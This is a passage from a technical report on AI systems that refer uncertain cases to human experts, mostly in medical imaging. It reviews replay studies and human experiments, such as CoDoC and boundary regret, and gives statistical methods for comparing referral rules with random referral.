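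There is better evidence that ranking the photographs identified the algorithm's errors. When Raghu and colleagues ranked them by the algorithm's uncertainty, the algorithm could classify 35% of them on its own without making an error. Ranking by the predicted difference between the doctors' and the algorithm's error raised this to 44%. All the algorithm's errors were then among the other 56%, where its error rate was about 7%.

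Even the simple uncertainty ranking beat both the algorithm alone and the doctors alone, and ranking by the predicted difference did better still. Ranking by the true difference did much better than both rankings. It uses the correct labels and the doctors' actual grades, so no working system could fully match it, but the large gap suggests that better predictions of the algorithm's and the doctors' error rates would help.

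### Breast cancer and tuberculosis screening

Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, tested a referral system called CoDoC on recorded screening decisions. A version of the paper appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. CoDoC works with an existing diagnostic model and does not use the images. For each case, it learns from the model's score for the likelihood of disease, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. It estimates how the clinician's advantage over the model varies with the score, then refers cases with scores at which the clinician does better. These scores usually form a band in the middle of the range, and the model decides the cases with the highest and lowest scores.

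Few people who attend screening have cancer, so a band chosen by searching for the best thresholds can depend on a handful of cases. CoDoC smooths its estimates to reduce this dependence. Smoothing made almost no difference on large training sets, but it improved results on new cases when the training set was a small American one.

The British test used mammograms from 25,856 women, of whom 414 had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. British women attend screening every three years, so this period includes cancers that the original readers missed and the next screening found. In Britain, two people read each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements. Compared with that practice, CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% while finding as many cancers, and cut the clinicians' reading work by 66%.

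Dvijotham and colleagues compared CoDoC with the clinicians alone and the model alone, but not with random referral. Their figures are enough to estimate that baseline, because under random referral sensitivity (the share of diseased people the system flags) and specificity (the share of healthy people it clears) lie on a straight line between the model's values and the clinicians'. Each pair in the table gives sensitivity, then specificity, in per cent. The expert in every row is a single reader.

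| Test | Share referred | Model alone | Clinician alone | Random referral (estimated) | CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British mammograms, tuned for sensitivity | 34% | 64.9 / 93.9 | 62.7 / 92.8 | 64.2 / 93.5 | 72.6 / 91.8 |
| British mammograms, tuned for specificity | 15% | 64.9 / 93.9 | 62.7 / 92.8 | 64.6 / 93.7 | 64.4 / 96.5 |
| American mammograms | 47% | 86.7 / 70.0 | 96.7 / 84.5 | 91.4 / 76.8 | 96.7 / 90.9 |
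| Tuberculosis, system 1 | 34% | 90.9 / 65.6 | 89.4 / 62.4 | 90.4 / 64.5 | 90.5 / 68.3 |
| Tuberculosis, system 2 | 27% | 89.5 / 62.5 | 89.4 / 62.4 | 89.5 / 62.5 | 89.3 / 64.2 |
| Tuberculosis, system 3 | 26% | 89.7 / 62.7 | 89.4 / 62.4 | 89.6 / 62.6 | 89.2 / 67.7 |

On the British mammograms, the single reader was worse than the model on both measures. Even so, CoDoC tuned for specificity gave about 270 fewer false alarms per 10,000 women than random referral, a G of about 2.7 percentage points, and found almost the same number of cancers.

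When tuned for sensitivity instead, CoDoC found about 14 more cancers per 10,000 women than random referral but caused about 170 more false alarms. If every error counts the same, G is about −1.6 points. G becomes positive only if a missed cancer counts at least about 13 times as much as a false alarm, a weighting that many screening programmes might accept.

These are approximations, because CoDoC also resets the score above which the model flags a case. On the American mammograms, CoDoC's specificity is about 14 points higher than random referral's, but some of that gain may come from the new threshold. A cleaner test would use CoDoC's threshold for random referral too.

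The tuberculosis experiment used chest X-rays from Bangladesh, five commercial systems and the recorded opinions of radiologists. The task was to decide who needed a laboratory test, whose result served as the label. CoDoC improved on three of the systems but not on the two most accurate ones. Dvijotham and colleagues checked whether a better rule could have helped those two. They allowed up to ten separate referral bands and fitted them directly to the test cases, which would normally exaggerate the benefit, but still found almost no improvement. For those two systems, they could not use the score to find any sizeable group of X-rays that were better left to a radiologist. A rule that used the X-ray itself might find one, since they tested only rules based on the score.

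On the British data, CoDoC also improved sensitivity, specificity or both for every reader whose answers had not been part of its training. It had no information about age, but it referred more women over 70, for whom the model was much less specific than the readers. In that group it made up much of the model's shortfall but did not outperform the reader.

All these results come from past decisions. In *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) call the work theoretical and say that using such a system safely would require learning how clinicians interact with AI.

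Later medical replays have mostly made the same kinds of comparison. *Simulating workload reduction with an AI-based prostate cancer detection pathway* (2025) increased the share of cases read only by the model in steps of 10% and compared the results with the radiologists' recorded performance. This shows how much work a hospital might save, but not whether selecting cases by uncertainty sent the right ones to the radiologists. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* (2025) found that radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the model at diagnosing early liver fibrosis, which is the kind of variation between cases that a referral rule needs.

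Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) replayed several radiologists' readings of chest X-rays in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*. Their rule could leave a case to the model, send it to a radiologist, or send it to a radiologist with the model's advice. It outperformed each of the three options used alone. On any measure that averages over cases, such as accuracy, a rule that beats every option used alone also beats choosing among them at random.

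### When a reading changes the decision

Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, replayed radiologists' recorded readings and used random referral as one of the baselines. Their system uses a statistical formula to combine the radiologist's answer with the model's into a new probability of disease, then makes the decision with the highest expected reward.

A reading is useful in such a system only if it changes the decision. Shah and colleagues measure its value by boundary regret:

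Boundary regret = expected reward of the best decision after the reading − expected reward of keeping the model's decision.

Both terms use the updated probability. Suppose the model gives an image a 40% chance of showing pneumonia. The probability rises to 70% if the radiologist says "pneumonia" and falls to 20% if the radiologist says "clear". For these to average 40%, the radiologist must say "pneumonia" 40% of the time. With a reward of 1 for any correct answer, the model alone would decide "clear". A reading of "pneumonia" changes the decision, and the expected reward is then 0.7 instead of 0.3, so the boundary regret is 0.4. A reading of "clear" leaves the decision unchanged, so the boundary regret is 0. The expected boundary regret before the reading is therefore 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

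If a correct "pneumonia" earns 5 and a correct "clear" earns 1, the best decision is "pneumonia" whenever the probability of pneumonia is above 1/6. All three probabilities in the example are above 1/6, so no reading can change the decision and the boundary regret is zero. If the two rewards are reversed, the threshold is 5/6 and the boundary regret is again zero. The radiologist's reading is equally informative in all three cases but has value only when the rewards are equal.

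Shah and colleagues proved that, with exact probabilities, the average boundary regret equals the value of consulting the human. This value is the case advantage as used in this report, with h as the average loss after the two answers are combined. Ranking by average boundary regret is then the best ranking derived earlier. In practice, the system has to estimate this regret by predicting the radiologist's answer, and the estimates can be wrong.

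The experiment used 500 chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection, five radiologists and five conditions, such as fluid around the lungs, giving 25 pairs of a radiologist and a condition. The researchers judged each radiologist's answers against labels based on the votes of the other four, so that no radiologist influenced the labels used to judge them. They used 30% of the images to adjust the model's probabilities and about 350 images per pair for the tests. They divided the test images so that the rule that ranked an image was never trained on that image.

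They compared several ways of choosing images for review:

- boundary regret;
- the model's uncertainty;
- predictive gain, the expected improvement in the probabilities, whether or not the decision would change;
- a learned deferral rule, which a logistic regression trained to predict when the radiologist's answer would improve the decision;
- random choice.

An appendix added a second learned rule that used a small decision tree instead of the logistic regression. The table shows the increase in average reward compared with no review when the rewards were equal.

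| Images reviewed | Random | Boundary regret | Uncertainty | Predictive gain | Learned rule (logistic) | Learned rule (tree) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0184 | 0.0459 | 0.0395 | 0.0209 | 0.0152 | 0.0398 |
| 10% | 0.0392 | 0.0883 | 0.0743 | 0.0455 | 0.0289 | 0.0800 |
| 20% | 0.0761 | 0.1638 | 0.1438 | 0.0915 | 0.0697 | 0.1523 |
| 50% | 0.2022 | 0.3325 | 0.2797 | 0.2544 | 0.2485 | 0.3253 |

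With equal rewards, the increase in reward equals the fall in the error rate, so subtracting the random column gives G. At 5%, G is 2.75 percentage points for boundary regret, 2.14 for the tree, 2.11 for uncertainty and only 0.25 for predictive gain. The logistic rule has a G of −0.32 points and beats random choice only when radiologists review half the images.

The logistic rule's failure is weak evidence about learned rules in general, since the tree had the same inputs, training target and data. The logistic rule may have failed because a logistic regression tends to rank images in one direction along the model's probability. With equal rewards, the most useful reviews are near the middle of the range, which a tree can pick out. Each rule also had only 280 training images at a time, and Shah and colleagues point out that a sufficiently flexible learned rule with the same aim could find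 the same ranking as boundary regret.

The gains are large partly because the model was poor. When radiologists reviewed a random half of the images, the error rate fell by 0.2022, or about 0.40 per reviewed image. Since a review can only correct an error the model made, the model must have been wrong on at least about 40% of these yes-or-no questions. Some of the corrections may not have needed a radiologist. The formula that combines the model's and the radiologist's answers can correct a consistent bias in the model's probabilities, but only for the reviewed images. A fairer test would correct that bias on every image before choosing which to review.

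Boundary regret's advantage over uncertainty was also less clear in a larger test with six versions of the model and eight radiologists, or 240 pairs in all. At the 5% budget, boundary regret raised the reward by 0.0407 and uncertainty by 0.0403, compared with 0.0195 for random choice, so both had a G of about 2.1 points. Boundary regret had a larger lead over uncertainty at larger budgets. The logistic rule again did worse than random choice at 5%, raising the reward by 0.0101.

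The other two reward schemes changed which method worked. When a correct positive earned five times as much as a correct negative, boundary regret gained 0.0514 at the 5% budget, the logistic rule 0.0477 and random choice 0.0313. A simple ranking by distance from the 1/6 threshold gained 0.0490, almost as much as boundary regret. When a correct negative earned five times as much as a correct positive, reviews rarely changed a decision, and no method gained more than 0.0035 at any budget. Choosing by uncertainty gained nothing, slightly less than random choice, because it selected images with probabilities near 1/2 when only those near the 5/6 threshold mattered.

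Shah and colleagues also tested choosing images based on the wrong rewards. They ranked images by boundary regret under equal rewards, then scored the results with five times the reward for a correct positive. At budgets up to 20%, this ranking selected none of the images selected by the ranking for the correct rewards. Compared with an average reward of about 0.769 without review, the mismatched ranking gained about 0.038 at the 5% budget, slightly more than random choice. At 50% it gained about 0.214, less than the 0.266 from random choice. When the rewards really were equal, ranking by boundary regret had easily beaten random choice.

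### Referral to a less accurate model

A second AI model can stand in for the human expert in a replay, which makes the assumption about behaviour safe. Li (2026), in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, used this design with a second model that was less accurate on average than the first.

The task was to read a report of a medical trial and decide whether an outcome had significantly increased, significantly decreased or shown no significant difference. Li trained a small model for this and used Gemma 4 31B, a much larger general model with no training on the task, as the expert. On 1,218 test questions, the small model was right on 92.69% and Gemma on 87.52%, so the expert's average advantage was −5.17 percentage points.

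Li registered the analysis in October 2026, before the small model had made any test predictions, and fixed the four referral rates in advance. The table gives the combined accuracy. The oracle uses the correct answers to refer the questions that only Gemma gets right.

| Questions referred | Random | Small model's lowest confidence | Learned rule | Gemma's highest confidence | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
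| 10% | 92.18% | 93.35% | 93.35% | 92.69% | 95.73% |
| 20% | 91.66% | 91.71% | 91.63% | 92.61% | 95.73% |
| 30% | 91.14% | 89.66% | 89.66% | 92.45% | 95.73% |
| 50% | 90.11% | 87.68% | 87.77% | 92.61% | 95.73% |

Referring the cases on which the small model is least confident beats random referral when 10% of cases are referred (G = 1.17 percentage points), roughly matches it at 20% (0.05), and does worse at 30% (−1.48) and 50% (−2.43).

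The error counts explain the change. With 10% of questions referred, Gemma made eight fewer errors than the small model on those 121 questions, an advantage of 6.6 points, although it was 6.5 points worse on the rest. Referral at this rate therefore also beat the small model alone, but by only eight answers. Li gives no interval for that difference and does not claim an improvement.

At 20%, the two models' errors rose together almost exactly:

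| Questions | Small model's errors | Gemma's errors |
|---|---|---|
| 243 referred | 64 (26.3%) | 76 (31.3%) |
| 975 kept | 25 (2.6%) | 76 (7.8%) |

The small model's error rate is 23.8 points higher on the referred questions than on the kept ones, and Gemma's is 23.5 points higher. The slope b is therefore about 0.99, so the gain G = (1 − b)·Cov(D, m) is almost zero. Confidence identified the small model's errors very well, reducing selective risk from 7.3% to 2.6%, but Gemma also made more errors on the referred questions.

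At a 50% referral rate, Gemma did 10 points worse than the small model on the half referred by confidence and only 0.3 points worse on the half kept. Referring the other half would therefore have lowered performance less.

The learned rule, which Li had fitted on separate questions, was no better than confidence. Their results differed by at most about 0.1 points. The rule had little to learn from, because Gemma was right and the small model wrong on only 37 test questions, while the reverse was true of 100. Referring those 37 would have raised accuracy by 3 points, as the oracle shows, but the test doesn't show that they could be identified from the available information.

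Ranking questions by Gemma's own confidence gave a positive G at every referral rate, reaching 2.50 points when half the questions went to Gemma, but it never did better than the small model alone. It mostly sent Gemma questions that both models answered correctly. This avoided the losses of random referral but did not correct more errors than it added. It also required running Gemma on every question, which costs about eight times as much as running the small model.

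Li released the small model with referral switched off. Li decided this before the test, because referring cases to Gemma had lowered accuracy at every rate tried with an earlier version.

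## Experiments with people who receive the referred cases

Replays assume that an expert makes the same errors on a case however it reaches them. *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening* (2019) states this assumption openly. The researchers removed the mammograms with the lowest AI scores from recorded readings and found that the radiologists' performance held steady, "assuming invariance of reader behavior". No radiologist had read the reduced set, so testing the assumption requires an experiment with people.

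### How a change in behaviour affects the gain

If the expert's error probability on a case changes from h under the lottery to h′ under the rule, the system risk under the rule is

E[(1 − D)·m + D·h′] = E[m] − E[D·(m − h)] + E[D·(h′ − h)].

Subtracting this from the risk under random referral gives the formula stated earlier for an expert whose behaviour changes:

G = Cov(D, m − h) − E[D·(h′ − h)].

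The second term is the behaviour term. The rule loses its whole advantage when the expert's error rate on the referred cases rises by an average of Cov(D, m − h)/d.

For the better of the two radiologists in the hospital example, the covariance is 0.022 and d is 0.2, so the break-even rise is 11 percentage points. This radiologist would have to make 42 errors on the 200 low-confidence images, instead of 20, to cancel the rule's advantage. The break-even rise can be much smaller for other experts. Suppose a third radiologist would also make 60 errors on all 1,000 images, but 40 of them on the low-confidence ones. The rule then leaves 90 errors and the lottery leaves 92. If seeing only difficult images raises this radiologist's error rate on them from 20% to 21%, the two extra errors cancel the gain.

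Recorded answers usually come from people who read every case with no AI involved, so they were collected under neither the rule nor the lottery. If experts become careless to the same degree whenever a computer hands them cases, results worsen equally under the rule and the lottery and G stays the same, although the system does get worse compared with the model alone. An experiment that compares referral with ordinary work can therefore find a real change in behaviour that has no effect on G.

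### Telling people that the AI has deferred

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people recruited online whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Each person saw 80 photographs, all of which an AI system had referred, though nobody told the participants this. The photographs came with one of four messages, and each person saw 20 photographs with each message.

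| Message with the photograph | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The AI has deferred | 61.9% |
| The AI's prediction | about 56% |
| Both | about 59% |

The last two figures follow from the published averages. The 3.5-point difference between the first two rows is too large to put down to chance. Bondi and colleagues suggest that participants took the notice to mean that a photograph was difficult and concentrated harder. They did not measure this directly, and they recommend collecting data such as response times to find out why the notice helped. The notice may also have lowered accuracy on the other photographs. Every participant saw all four messages, so they may have assumed that the AI could handle photographs without a notice and looked at them less carefully.

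An effect of this size would matter in the hospital. If a deferral notice under the rule lowered the struggling radiologist's error rate on the 200 referred images by 3.5 points, it would prevent seven errors and raise G from −0.3 to 0.4 percentage points. However, the participants were not experts. Two specialists who work with the Serengeti images took the same survey, and both were more accurate with the notice. Two people are too few to establish whether the notice helps experts in general.

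Showing the AI's prediction had a different effect, which depended on whether the AI was right. The researchers had chosen the photographs so that it was right on half of them. Compared with no message, showing only the prediction lowered people's accuracy by 8.7 points on the photographs the AI got wrong and raised it by 5.1 points on those it got right. Showing the prediction affects G through the covariance, because it makes the person's errors follow the model's more closely. In the hospital, the classifier is right on 90% of all images but on only 75% of the low-confidence ones. If the same two effects held there, showing the prediction would lower the radiologist's error rate by about 3.7 points under the lottery and 1.7 points under the rule. G would then fall by about 0.4 points, even though the radiologist would be more accurate under both.

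The experiment measures only the effect of the message. Every photograph was a referred one, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done better or worse on the same photographs mixed in with ordinary ones.

### Clinicians who see that a prediction is missing

Telling trained professionals that the AI had abstained seems to have done some harm. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, recruited 259 clinicians in nine American states. They used written cases based on 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure, which has three common causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient may have any combination of these, so each case required three separate treatment decisions.

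Each clinician first treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For those six, 125 clinicians saw all of the AI's predictions. The other 134 saw only some, and for the rest they were told that the model "defers to you". The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. Of the 135 predictions, they withheld 28, about 90% of which were wrong. The table covers only the decisions that those 28 predictions applied to.

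| Clinicians' decisions | No AI | All predictions shown | These predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| False negatives (condition left untreated) | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| False positives (treatment without the condition) | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Wrong predictions misled the clinicians. Withholding them brought the rate of unnecessary treatment back to its level without AI, but the rate of missed treatment was still 11 points higher than without AI, a statistically significant increase. Accuracy remained 7 points lower, though this difference was not statistically significant. Jabbour and colleagues point out that missed treatment may do more harm than unnecessary treatment in these patients, so counting both errors equally could understate the harm.

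The cases without AI always came first, so some of the change from that baseline may reflect order or tiredness. The comparison between the two AI groups is more reliable because the researchers assigned clinicians to them at random. Between those groups, clinicians made far fewer false positive errors when the wrong predictions were hidden, but no fewer false negative errors.

Clinicians may have taken a missing AI prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had to confirm before continuing that it was not. They may also have given more weight to the conditions with predictions. False negatives rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and by only 2 among those who had. This comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, so experience may not explain the difference.

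Clinicians made every decision in this experiment, even when they saw a prediction, so system risk and G can't be calculated. The closest parallel to referral is when the AI withholds its prediction and the clinician, knowing that it has abstained, decides without help. If experts take abstention as a sign that the patient is healthy, they could take referral the same way. The distraction from other predictions would arise only if a system answered some questions about a patient and referred others, as a chest X-ray system that checks for several diseases might.

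The size of the effect is harder to apply to the hospital. If the whole 7-point rise in errors occurred under the rule and none of it under the lottery, the better radiologist would make 14 more errors, and G would fall from 2.2 to 0.8 points. But if randomly referred cases carried the same notice, radiologists might misread it there too, and that part of the harm would cancel out. Real rules also can't use the true diagnosis to choose cases. The classifier is usually right on the hospital's low-confidence images, whereas most of the withheld predictions were wrong.

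### A comparison group with random images

Only one of the experiments described here gave some participants a random selection of cases. In that experiment, reported in *Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues, 2023), 196 people sorted distorted photographs into 16 classes, such as "bear" and "boat". Following Raghu and colleagues, the AI system used one network to classify each image and another to predict whether a person would classify it correctly. It referred an image when the second network's confidence score was higher than the first's.

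The researchers divided participants at random into three groups, and each person classified 20 images. Two groups received referred images, but only one of them knew the images had been referred. The third received images drawn from the whole test set.

| Images | Participants' accuracy | AI's accuracy on such images |
|---|---|---|
| Referred, participants told | 84.5% | 60% |
| Referred, participants not told | 83.7% | 60% |
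| Random | 67.1% | 75.8% |

The AI and the informed group together reached 80.0% accuracy, 4.2 points more than the AI alone. People beat the AI by 24.5 points on referred images, so the referral rate must have been about 17% (4.2 / 24.5). Random referral at that rate would give 0.83 × 75.8% + 0.17 × 67.1%, or about 74.3%, so G is about 5.7 percentage points. Unlike a gain from a replay, this figure includes the effect of any change in behaviour, because the participants actually worked through a set of referred images.

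Telling people about the referral made almost no difference. The 0.8-point gap between the informed and uninformed groups was well within chance variation and would change system risk by only about 0.13 points.

The behaviour term could be larger than that, since both groups saw similar sets of cases. Participants who received referred images also felt more capable, and Hemmer and colleagues conclude that this confidence partly explains their higher accuracy. But the system picked images that people were likely to get right, and easy images would raise both confidence and accuracy. The 17-point difference between the groups therefore combines the effect of the choice of images with that of any change in how people worked.

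The experiment probably produced the data needed to separate a change in people's behaviour from the effect of which images they received. The random group had about 65 people, and about 220 of their 1,300 answers should have been on images that the system would have referred. If the other groups did better on those same images, the difference would be due to a change in behaviour. However, Hemmer and colleagues report only the overall average for each group.

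### When disease is more common in the pile

A rule that refers suspicious mammograms sends the radiologist a higher share of cancers than random referral would. This can change how readily the radiologist calls an image abnormal. In visual search experiments, people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) describes an early experiment in which the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) attributes such changes mainly to a shift in how much evidence people require before they report a target, and much less to a loss of ability to see it.

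*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) compared two sets of readings of the same 758 Swedish mammograms. The first came from ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. The second came from different radiologists, who read only these mammograms and were not told that half belonged to women with cancer. In both settings, two radiologists read each mammogram and discussed it if either found it suspicious.

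| Result | Ordinary screening | Pile with 50% cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found (of 379) | 232 | 307 |
| False alarms (of 379 healthy women) | 6 | 124 |
| Total error rate | 20.2% | 25.9% |

In the second setting, the radiologists found 75 more cancers but raised 118 more false alarms. They did worse by 5.7 points if every error counts the same, but better if a missed cancer counts as much as two false alarms. Most sets of referred cases would contain far less cancer than this one, so false alarms would carry more weight in the total, though the shift between the two settings would probably be smaller.

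Al-Bazzaz and colleagues believe that the radiologists gradually noticed how common cancer was and, without meaning to, became readier to suspect it. The figures suggest that this was not the only change. Signal detection theory measures the ability to tell two kinds of image apart by

d′ = z(share of cancers found) − z(share of healthy women flagged),

where z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. A person who merely becomes readier to report cancer keeps the same d′, provided that signs of cancer vary equally among healthy and diseased women. Here it fell from about 2.4 to 1.3. With d′ unchanged, the radiologists could have found 81% of cancers while flagging about 6% of healthy women, but they flagged 33%.

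A likely reason is that the second group had no earlier mammograms or patient histories to consult. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026), senior readers took an extra look at 1,345 cases that AI had flagged in live screening and dismissed more than half after checking earlier images. The Swedish comparison therefore can't show how much of the difference came from the larger share of cancers.

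Feedback also affects these shifts. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, asked novices and medical professionals to identify blast cells, abnormal white blood cells that are often a sign of leukaemia. The share of blast cells fell from 50% to 20% during the experiment. When participants learned after each answer whether they were right, both groups became more reluctant to report a blast cell as the share fell, though the change was smaller among professionals. Without feedback, there was little or no change in either group.

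Novices who began with feedback remained reluctant to call cells blasts in the next part of the experiment, even though half the cells were blasts again and feedback had stopped. A radiologist who moves between ordinary screening and a referral pile might also carry habits from one to the other. Radiologists seldom learn right away whether they were right, so their habits could shift more slowly than the novices' did. But they already know that cancer is rare in ordinary screening, which might make the shift faster.

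### Fatigue and the length of the work

Two methods from 2026 allow for experts who tire. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) simulates an expert whose accuracy first improves and then declines as referred cases accumulate. Each case adds the same amount to the workload, however difficult it is. If a rule and a lottery refer the same number of cases in a session, the expert makes the same number of errors on average under both, so fatigue of this kind has no effect on G.

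An expert's performance can also vary with the time of day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a workshop with 197 radiologists whose specificity fell from 82.7% early in the morning to 71.7% late in the morning. The paper's method tracks an expert's recent performance and refers fewer cases when it drops. A rule that uses such information can beat random referral through the ordinary covariance, because the expert's current condition is now one of the features. Mou and colleagues tested the method only on simulated experts, some of which followed the accuracy curves of real people who had labelled photographs.

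Neither method addresses whether 200 difficult images tire a radiologist more than 200 ordinary ones. The difficult ones almost certainly take longer to read. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) reports reading times from German screening, where radiologists still read every examination but could see which ones the AI had tagged as normal. They averaged 39 seconds on the tagged examinations, which were 56.7% of the total, and 67 seconds on the others. At those speeds, 200 randomly chosen examinations would take about 2.8 hours and 200 untagged ones about 3.7 hours. Radiologists may hurry through examinations tagged as normal, which could explain some of the difference.

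A lottery that refers the same number of cases may therefore take less of the expert's time. In this example, if the hospital's limit is the expert's hours, the lottery could refer about 30% more examinations than the rule. Comparing the two at equal numbers of cases would then make the rule look better than it is whenever the expert is more accurate than the model.

### An experiment to isolate the behaviour term

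A new experiment could make the comparison missing from Hemmer and colleagues' results. The researchers would take 1,000 images with known diagnoses and record which 200 the rule refers. They would randomly assign radiologists to two groups. Everyone in the first group would read the 200 referred images, while each radiologist in the second would read a separate random sample of 200 from all 1,000.

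The rule would also refer about 40 of the images in each random sample. The first group's error rate on the rule's images, minus the second group's error rate on the same images, estimates the average of h′ − h. Multiplying this difference by 0.2 gives the behaviour term. Each image would need equal weight in both groups, so that a chance excess of difficult images in the random samples didn't distort the result.

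With 20 radiologists in each group, the first group would produce 4,000 readings of these images and the second about 800. If error rates are near 10%, the margin of error on the difference is about 2.3 points, which corresponds to about 0.5 points of G. Differences among radiologists would widen this margin. An experiment of this size could detect the 11-point rise that cancels the better radiologist's gain, but not the 1-point rise that cancels the third radiologist's. Adding more of the rule's images to the random samples would provide more readings, but the samples would no longer match what random referral produces.

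Half of each group could read a message that the computer had passed the images to them, which is true of both piles, and the other half could receive no message. This would separate the effect of the message from that of the pile. A message that the computer was unsure would be true only of the rule's pile, so it should be tested in a further comparison of the two arrangements as a hospital would run them. Both groups should have access to earlier images and receive the same feedback, if any. The sessions should last as long as a normal shift, so that radiologists have time to notice how common disease is in their pile and to get tired.

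## Measuring the gain in a working system

Once a hospital starts using a referral rule, the radiologist reads only the images the rule refers. The hospital can still run the classifier on every image, and over time it may learn most patients' true diagnoses. But it doesn't know what the radiologist would have said about the 800 images the rule did not refer, so h(x) is unknown for those images.

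### What the missing answers hide

As before, A₁ is the mean case advantage among referred cases, A₀ is the mean among kept cases and E[A] is the mean over all cases. Multiplying the difference between A₁ and E[A] by the referral rate gives the gain:

G = d × (A₁ − E[A]).

The hospital's records supply d and A₁. They don't supply E[A], because four-fifths of the cases in that average have no expert answer.

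In the earlier example, the model errs on 5% of 800 easy cases and 40% of 200 hard ones, and a rule refers the hard cases. If the records show that the expert errs on 30% of the hard cases, A₁ is 0.10. The same records are consistent with a G of 0.0112, if the expert would err on 2% of the easy cases, and a G of 0.056, if the expert would err on 30% of them.

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) fills this gap with an assumption. It evaluates 16 AI systems that audit patient records, using 750 cases. Each system accepts its own audit if its stated confidence is high enough and otherwise sends it to a clinician. No clinician reviewed the referred audits, so the paper assumes that each has a 90% chance of ending up correct. With h constant, G equals Cov(D, m), so any confidence score that picks out the system's errors beats random referral by assumption.

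Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that referred cases may be harder to review, and they calculate the lowest review success rate at which a system would still pass. They don't compare their rule with random referral, but their figures allow a rough comparison. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but clinicians had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's audits and 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. The threshold had to give 81% accuracy on the cases used to set it. With the same assumed review success rate, random referral would reach 81% by sending about 48% of GPT-5.4's audits to review and 49% of Sonnet 5's. Referring by confidence therefore reduced the share of audits reviewed by roughly 8 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 19 for Sonnet 5, if clinicians are equally good on every audit.

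Without any assumption about the expert, the records still set a lower limit on G. On the kept cases, an expert can't prevent more errors than the model makes there, so A₀ is at most the selective risk. Therefore

G ≥ d(1 − d) × (A₁ − selective risk).

For the expert who errs on 30% of the hard cases, the limit is 0.16 × (0.10 − 0.05) = 0.008, so G must be positive. In the hospital, selective risk is 6.25%, and the limit is 1.4 percentage points for the better radiologist and −0.6 for the one who struggles. With enough records to keep chance variation small, the hospital can establish a gain for the better radiologist from those records alone, but it can't tell whether there is one for the other. To find out, or to measure the size of either gain, it needs some expert answers on kept images.

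### Auditing a sample of the kept cases

The hospital can get these answers by drawing kept images at random and adding them to the radiologist's pile. Nothing should mark them as audit images, since people may read an image differently when they know why they received it. For each audited image, the hospital subtracts the radiologist's error from the classifier's. The result is 1 if only the classifier was wrong, −1 if only the radiologist was wrong, and 0 otherwise. The estimate of G is

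d(1 − d) × (mean difference on referred images − mean difference on kept images).

If n₁ referred and n₀ kept images enter the calculation, and the differences have variances V₁ and V₀ in the two groups, the standard error is

d(1 − d) × √(V₁/n₁ + V₀/n₀).

If an audit reading reveals a missed pneumonia, the hospital will treat the patient. The calculation should still use the classifier's original answer, because that answer would have stood without the audit.

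Palomba and colleagues reject an evaluation method that requires deciding at random who answers, calling this impractical and possibly unethical when the alternative to the classifier is a human expert. The objection is fair when patients would be denied a radiologist at random. An audit only adds readings, so every patient the rule refers still gets a radiologist's reading.

The table gives a worked example of an audit of 200 easy and 200 hard cases, assuming that the model and the expert err independently within each group. The variance of the difference is then m(1 − m) + h(1 − h).

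| Quantity | Expert errs on 6% of all cases | Expert errs on 2% of easy and 30% of hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, referred (hard) | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Mean difference, kept (easy) | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| Variance, referred | 0.296 | 0.450 |
| Variance, kept | 0.104 | 0.067 |
| G | 0.056 | 0.0112 |
| Standard error | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| Typical 95% interval | 0.042 to 0.070 | −0.005 to 0.027 |

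For the expert who errs on 6%, 200 cases of each kind are plenty. For the other expert, an audit of this size would detect the gain only about 28% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting it with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of audited cases in each group must be

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (V₁ + V₀) / (A₁ − A₀)² = 7.85 × 0.517 / 0.07², or about 830.

The model must process about 4,150 cases to find 830 hard ones. The expert reads all the hard cases anyway, so only the 830 easy ones are extra work. If the hospital waits until the expert has answered 2,000 hard cases, it can audit about 170 easy ones and get the same statistical power, because most of the uncertainty comes from the hard cases.

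Errors that the model and the expert share also reduce the number of cases needed. They don't change G if the features can't reveal them, but they make the differences less variable. If the model also gets wrong every case the expert gets wrong, about 190 cases per group are enough instead of 830.

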